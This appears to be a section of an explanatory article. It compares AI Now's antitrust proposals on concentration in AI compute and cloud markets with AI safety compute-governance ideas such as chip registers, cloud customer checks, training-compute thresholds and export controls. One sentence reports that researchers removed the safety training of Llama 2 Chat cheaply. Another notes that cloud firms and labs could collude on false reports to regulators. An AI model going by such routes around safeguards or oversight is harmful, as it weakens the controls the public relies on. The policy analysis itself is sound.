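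Narechania and Sitaraman reply that integration can also suppress innovation, because investors avoid markets in which a dominant platform could crush a start-up. They also argue that waiting to regulate favours incumbents, because regulators know little about a new technology, and by the time they understand it, its owners have the political power to resist them.

### Why not just enforce existing law?

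In the FTC comment, Vipra and Myers West listed conduct that might already be illegal and suggested that the FTC investigate it. Microsoft had threatened to charge high fees to search engines that used Bing's results and also developed alternatives to ChatGPT. Nvidia had favoured certain customers for early H100s. The unusual structure of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI might have been a way around the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the government of large mergers.

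Such cases are hard to win in American courts. To prove predatory pricing, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant was likely to recover its losses later. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that AT&T charged rival internet providers high wholesale prices while selling its own retail service cheaply. Because AT&T had no duty to sell to those rivals, it had no duty to give them a fair margin. A cloud company accused of overcharging a rival lab could make the same defence. Narechania and Sitaraman add that cases take years and deal with one company at a time, which is why they prefer rules that apply in advance.

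Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers, is a good candidate for such rules. Albrecht and Manne say it benefits small companies, which can choose among many models without building their own. Vipra and Myers West say Amazon can use it to turn its power in infrastructure into a share of the model market. Both can be right, since Amazon runs the marketplace and also sells its own models there. Vipra and Korinek warn that rules for online platforms can't be applied unchanged to AI models, because a model doesn't necessarily bring buyers and sellers together. Since Bedrock does bring them together, rules on fair ranking and on Amazon's use of its sellers' data would fit it fairly well.

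### What if AI models are a natural monopoly?

Separation might still leave a single dominant developer. Vipra and Korinek argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, because training is expensive but serving each extra customer costs little. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $2 a year per user to run, one company with 100 million users spends an average of $12 per user in the first year. If two companies each train such a model and share those users, the average rises to $22.

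Vipra and Korinek propose keeping the market open to new entrants and regulating the leading developers like public utilities, with standards for quality, safety and equal access, and possibly limits on prices. They would also watch for companies extending a monopoly in models into neighbouring markets, and would break companies up only as a last resort. Their approach is more cautious than that of the AI Now report, which Vipra also co-wrote, but the two are compatible. Separation can keep a monopoly in one layer from spreading to another, but it can't make the first layer competitive.

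No such monopoly has appeared so far. According to Akimitsu, the largest supplier on OpenRouter had only 19% of usage in July 2026. However, these data combine frontier models with cheaper ones, for which Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition. They also said demand might be large enough to support several leading developers. As training costs rise, fewer companies will be able to stay at the frontier, so their argument may fit a later stage of the market better than the current one.

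### How far can antitrust reach?

Akimitsu objects that antitrust cannot reach the tightest chokepoints because they are abroad or controlled by states. Merger review cannot create a second maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines or take over China's gallium refining. Akimitsu would rely instead on export controls, industrial policy and new sources of supply.

The seven proposals offer little here. TSMC has no cloud or AI business to separate from its chip manufacturing. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest requiring chip manufacturers to serve all customers equally while supply is short, which would distribute capacity more fairly but not increase it.

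But location is a less serious obstacle than Akimitsu suggests. ASML is within the EU's jurisdiction, and the United States can act against foreign companies that do business in the US. More importantly, Nvidia is an American company with a larger share of its market than any cloud provider has, so US regulators can bring antitrust cases against it even if they can't reach the chokepoints further upstream.

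### What have authorities done?

The clearest success for early merger enforcement came before the report. In 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to many chipmakers. The FTC sued in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022. According to Vipra and Myers West, the FTC feared that Nvidia would restrict its rivals' access to Arm's technology and that Arm would stop developing AI functions that did not depend on Nvidia's hardware.

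The comment also credits the FTC with ensuring that no company controls both central processors and GPUs. That goes too far, because AMD and Intel both design both kinds of chip. The danger was that one chipmaker would own designs its competitors needed. Merger control also couldn't undo the dominance Nvidia had already built, largely by selling its own products.

Authorities have since examined that dominance more directly. French officials raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, according to press reports, and the US Department of Justice was investigating the company by 2024. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antimonopoly law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. None of these inquiries had forced a change in Nvidia's chip or software business by the end of 2025.

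Britain has gone further on cloud services. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended a market investigation in July 2025, finding that competition was not working well, as DCD reported in *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA*. The CMA planned to consider whether Amazon and Microsoft had "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules of conduct on them. On 16 October 2026 it proposed that status for Microsoft's business software, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026), and the consultation has since closed.

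On the same day, the CMA said that Amazon and Microsoft had reduced their switching fees but needed to do more (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). Customers still face barriers to changing provider or using several at once, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). These measures resemble the AI Now proposals on interoperability and conduct, but they don't stop a cloud company from developing AI models.

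In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish within about a year. Gatekeepers must follow extra rules, including those on interoperability and the use of customers' data. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban charges for switching cloud providers.

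### Workers and data

Vipra and Myers West also proposed banning noncompete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a rival. They reasoned that expensive compute makes specialists who can use it efficiently more valuable, so a shortage of them keeps new firms out. The FTC adopted a nationwide ban in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. The ban would probably have changed little for the many AI companies in California, which already refuses to enforce most noncompetes.

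The report proposes that governments ban companies from collecting sensitive data beyond what is strictly necessary, and from training AI on consumer data gathered for another purpose. Without these rules, Google, for example, could train AI on data from Gmail and Google Drive, which no start-up can match. The rules would reduce that advantage, but Vipra and Korinek note that the cost of complying with data protection law can fall more heavily on small companies.

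AI Now has continued to advocate structural change. Ramzanali lists its 2025 annual report, *Artificial Power*, among works that discuss or call for structural separation in the cloud market.

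## How does the report relate to AI safety proposals to govern compute?

Some AI safety researchers want governments to monitor, steer or restrict AI development by controlling compute, which is called compute governance. They study the same companies as AI Now, but worry mainly about the harm an advanced AI system could do, whoever owns it. Market concentration makes compute governance easier, since a few firms are easier to regulate than hundreds, while AI Now sees concentration as the problem. In practice the two programmes conflict less than this suggests, because antitrust would barely affect the tightest chokepoints and could make cloud companies better overseers of AI labs. They conflict most clearly over CUDA.

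### Why regulate chips?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI. It is detectable because a large training run takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas people can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also so concentrated that a rule aimed at one or two companies can affect nearly every advanced chip.

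These properties could give governments three capacities. Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI, for example through an international register that tracks each chip from factory to data centre. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, for example by subsidising work on cyber defence. Enforcement means making developers obey the rules, for example by limiting how many chips can work together or requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. Sastry and colleagues present these as possibilities and disagree among themselves about which are desirable.

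Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating the finished product, as regulators do in most industries, would be too late for the most dangerous AI, because thieves could copy a trained model and run it on far less hardware than it took to build. These low hardware requirements also limit their own approach, because controls on large data centres do little to stop others from altering a model once its developer publishes it. Researchers needed only $200 and one GPU to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

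### Customer checks, thresholds and export controls

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies verify their largest AI customers, much as banks must verify their clients' identities, record how much compute those customers use, and cut off any that break the law. The companies already have much of this information because they need it for billing. They could also use network traffic and similar signals to tell training from inference without reading a customer's data. A customer might split a training run between several providers to stay under a reporting limit, so each provider would need to monitor the rate of use as well as the total.

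In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify all foreign customers and report any that train the largest models. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to American developers of frontier models, because their systems could be just as dangerous.

Training-compute thresholds determine which models such rules cover. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences, because such models might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other laws use compute thresholds too. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers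 who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report serious safety incidents. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The Act's extra duties for such models have applied since August 2025, and regulators can impose fines from August 2026.

A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. With the peak speed that Sastry and colleagues use for the same chip, about 38,000 would be enough. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could do it in a little over two days. The 10²⁶ threshold was higher than any known training run in 2023, but it could now cover many models that are far from the frontier.

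Efficiency gains create the opposite problem, because a regulator could miss a model as capable as one it once considered dangerous. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5 a year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need only about 6 × 10²⁴ three years later, below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. They also accept that compute controls may only delay the spread of a given capability, giving society time to prepare defences.

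Export controls are the most forceful use of compute governance so far. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, and it later restricted the slower versions that Nvidia designed to comply. According to Vipra and Myers West, ASML needs the Dutch government's permission even to repair some of the machines that Chinese chipmakers already own.

American policy has since gone back and forth. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, recounts that the United States banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, in April 2025. A month later the Trump administration withdrew Biden's "diffusion" rule, which would have controlled where advanced chips could go worldwide, and that summer it let H20 sales resume. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved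 Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, a condition closer to a tariff than to a safety rule.

### Whose power is the problem?

Sastry and colleagues recognise that compute governance could itself concentrate power. They discuss a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all cutting-edge AI chips and decide when to release them, and warn that whoever ran it might become too powerful. They also warn that companies could capture the regulator, and that governments could use information about computing to invade privacy or suppress dissent. Their safeguards include judicial review and leaving consumer hardware alone. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

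However, most of these dangers come from the state. Sastry and colleagues write that control over computation is "fairly widely distributed", and mention only in a footnote that the supply of AI chips and large data centres is extremely concentrated. They add that existing providers do not seem to use this power for political or ideological purposes. This leaves out commercial purposes, which are AI Now's main concern. The restrictions FTC staff later found in cloud companies' deals with labs served commercial purposes. Five of the paper's nineteen authors were affiliated with OpenAI, which had one of these deals, although authorship did not imply endorsement by their employers.

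The two sides also disagree about public computing. Sastry and colleagues present the National AI Research Resource, a US plan to give researchers access to compute and data, as a way to narrow the gap between universities and industry. Vipra and Myers West object that the plan would probably involve renting compute from one of the large cloud companies. Researchers would get more compute, but public money would strengthen the firms they depend on.

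### What does AI Now say about the safety camp?

The report mentions safety proposals only briefly. One came from Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, who in September 2023 called for chip sales to be limited to companies that could show they used AI safely and ethically. Vipra and Myers West do not assess the idea beyond a general warning that such policies need "careful calibration". They do list Inflection AI, the start-up Suleyman then ran, among Nvidia's investments, which suggests a reason for caution. Inflection already had access to H100s, and complying with a test for buying chips would cost such a company less than it would cost a newcomer. If Nvidia applied the test itself, it would also gain another way to choose between customers.

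The report is harsher about unnamed people who promote export controls to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, "while ignoring near-term harms". The only source it cites for this is a 2022 paper on enforcing export controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That paper's title is about national security, so it is weak evidence about people worried about extinction. The charge would be unfair to Sastry and colleagues, whose paper appeared five months after the report and covers privacy and unequal access to compute, although it focuses more on catastrophic risk.

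The two camps are closer than this remark makes them seem. Vipra and Myers West take their figures on the growth of training compute from Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, and those on the gap between universities and industry from Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Sevilla and Besiroglu both worked at Epoch AI. The estimate of how many data centres could host an AI supercomputer comes from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who are among Sastry's co-authors. Pilz and Heim are also the source for a central part of AI Now's case, the claim that cloud companies give labs deep discounts to increase their own market share. Vipra has worked on both sides, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Jai Vipra*, a short biography that lists both AI Now and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim worked when both compute governance papers appeared.

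The report and the safety proposals also share an antitrust argument. Vipra and Myers West cite *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), a Verfassungsblog article by Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua that appeared in a series on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. Belfield and Hua argue that competition authorities can measure and divide compute more easily than talent or data, because employees may resign if a regulator moves them to another company, and the value of data depends on its quality and age. A later version (Belfield, 2023) gives the example of splitting a cloud provider into two companies with similar data centres. Belfield was later a lead author of Sastry's paper, which relies on much the same properties to argue that compute is easy to control for safety.

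### Would separate clouds be better overseers?

A cloud company that owns part of a lab has a financial interest in the lab's success. Heim and colleagues warn that this gives the company and the lab an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports to regulators. They suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers, and say that governments could use antitrust law to limit the partnerships where this incentive is strongest. Vipra and Myers West reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that separating labs from cloud companies would make it clear who is responsible for an AI system's safety.

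Separation would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it. An independent cloud company would still be reluctant to report a customer with a $100 billion contract. A company that trains models in its own data centres has no outside provider to watch it. Heim and colleagues would apply their rules to this internal use too, but the company would then be reporting on itself, so the government would need inspectors.

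AI Now's proposed duty to serve all customers equally can be compatible with cutting off dangerous ones. Airlines sell tickets to the general public but must refuse passengers who break security rules. Likewise, a cloud company could offer everyone the same terms and still turn away a developer that lacked a legally required licence. The regulator would have to decide who qualified, because a cloud company that made its own safety judgements could use safety as an excuse to refuse a rival.

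### Would more chip designers be harder to supervise?

More competition for Nvidia would mean more chip designers to regulate, but most of them would still depend on TSMC to make their chips. The chip register that Sastry and colleagues describe could start at the factory and cover every designer's products.

Building controls into chips would become harder, because each designer would have to add the necessary features and regulators would have to test every design for weaknesses. A cloud company's own chips are easy to track while they stay in its data centres. If Google had to sell its TPU business and the new owner sold chips to anyone, regulators would have to track them in many more places. That would make a register more expensive to run, but it is a poor reason to protect Nvidia's dominance, especially as the register does not yet exist.

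### Would opening up CUDA help China?

Vipra and Myers West cite experts who say the lack of Nvidia's CUDA software is the hardest part of the American export controls for China to overcome. They also propose separating Nvidia's software from its hardware or making it interoperable, but they don't connect the two points. If programs written for CUDA ran well on AMD's chips, the same methods would probably help Huawei, which designs AI chips in China.

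A regulator could try to share Nvidia's technical details only with approved companies, but information is much harder to contain than hardware, as Sastry and colleagues emphasise. They cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Tight secrecy would also exclude some of the start-ups that interoperability is supposed to help.

The conflict is real, but how much it matters in practice is uncertain. The claim about CUDA comes from a single news article from March 2023, and better software cannot replace advanced chips that China is unable to make. CUDA's dominance was also weakening without any new rule. PyTorch, a programming framework that Meta developed, already ran on several companies' hardware in 2023. An interoperability rule would probably speed up this change, so a government that values both competition and export controls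 would do better to rely on controls over chips and chipmaking equipment than on CUDA.

### Critics who reject compute controls

The Cairo Review essay accepts that governments may need to keep advanced AI away from terrorists, but calls it "clearly misguided" to use compute governance against China. It puts the cost to the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. It also argues that the controls have prevented the cooperation with China that any worldwide safety rules would require. If China's leaders believed that chips made in Taiwan had brought American companies close to a decisive lead, they might even act against the island.

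The cost estimate probably overstates the harm to Nvidia. The company had more orders than it could fill in 2023, so it could sell many of the chips barred from China to other buyers. The objection about cooperation is stronger. Countries can agree on safety rules while competing, as they did on nuclear weapons, but agreement is harder when one side is openly trying to hold back the other's industry. The essay's arguments are weaker against customer checks at home, which do not depend on treating China as an adversary.

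Other critics distrust central control of any kind. Sastry and colleagues cite the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard as warning that giving an authority power over large amounts of compute carries serious risks. Like AI Now, these critics fear concentrated power, but separating Amazon from Anthropic would not address their concern if a government agency then decided who could train a model.

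Export controls may also reduce the market concentration that makes them effective. Sastry and colleagues expect that cutting China off will give it more reason to build a supply chain without American technology. If China succeeds, Nvidia will face the strong competitor that AI Now wants, and the United States will have lost much of its ability to control who gets advanced chips.
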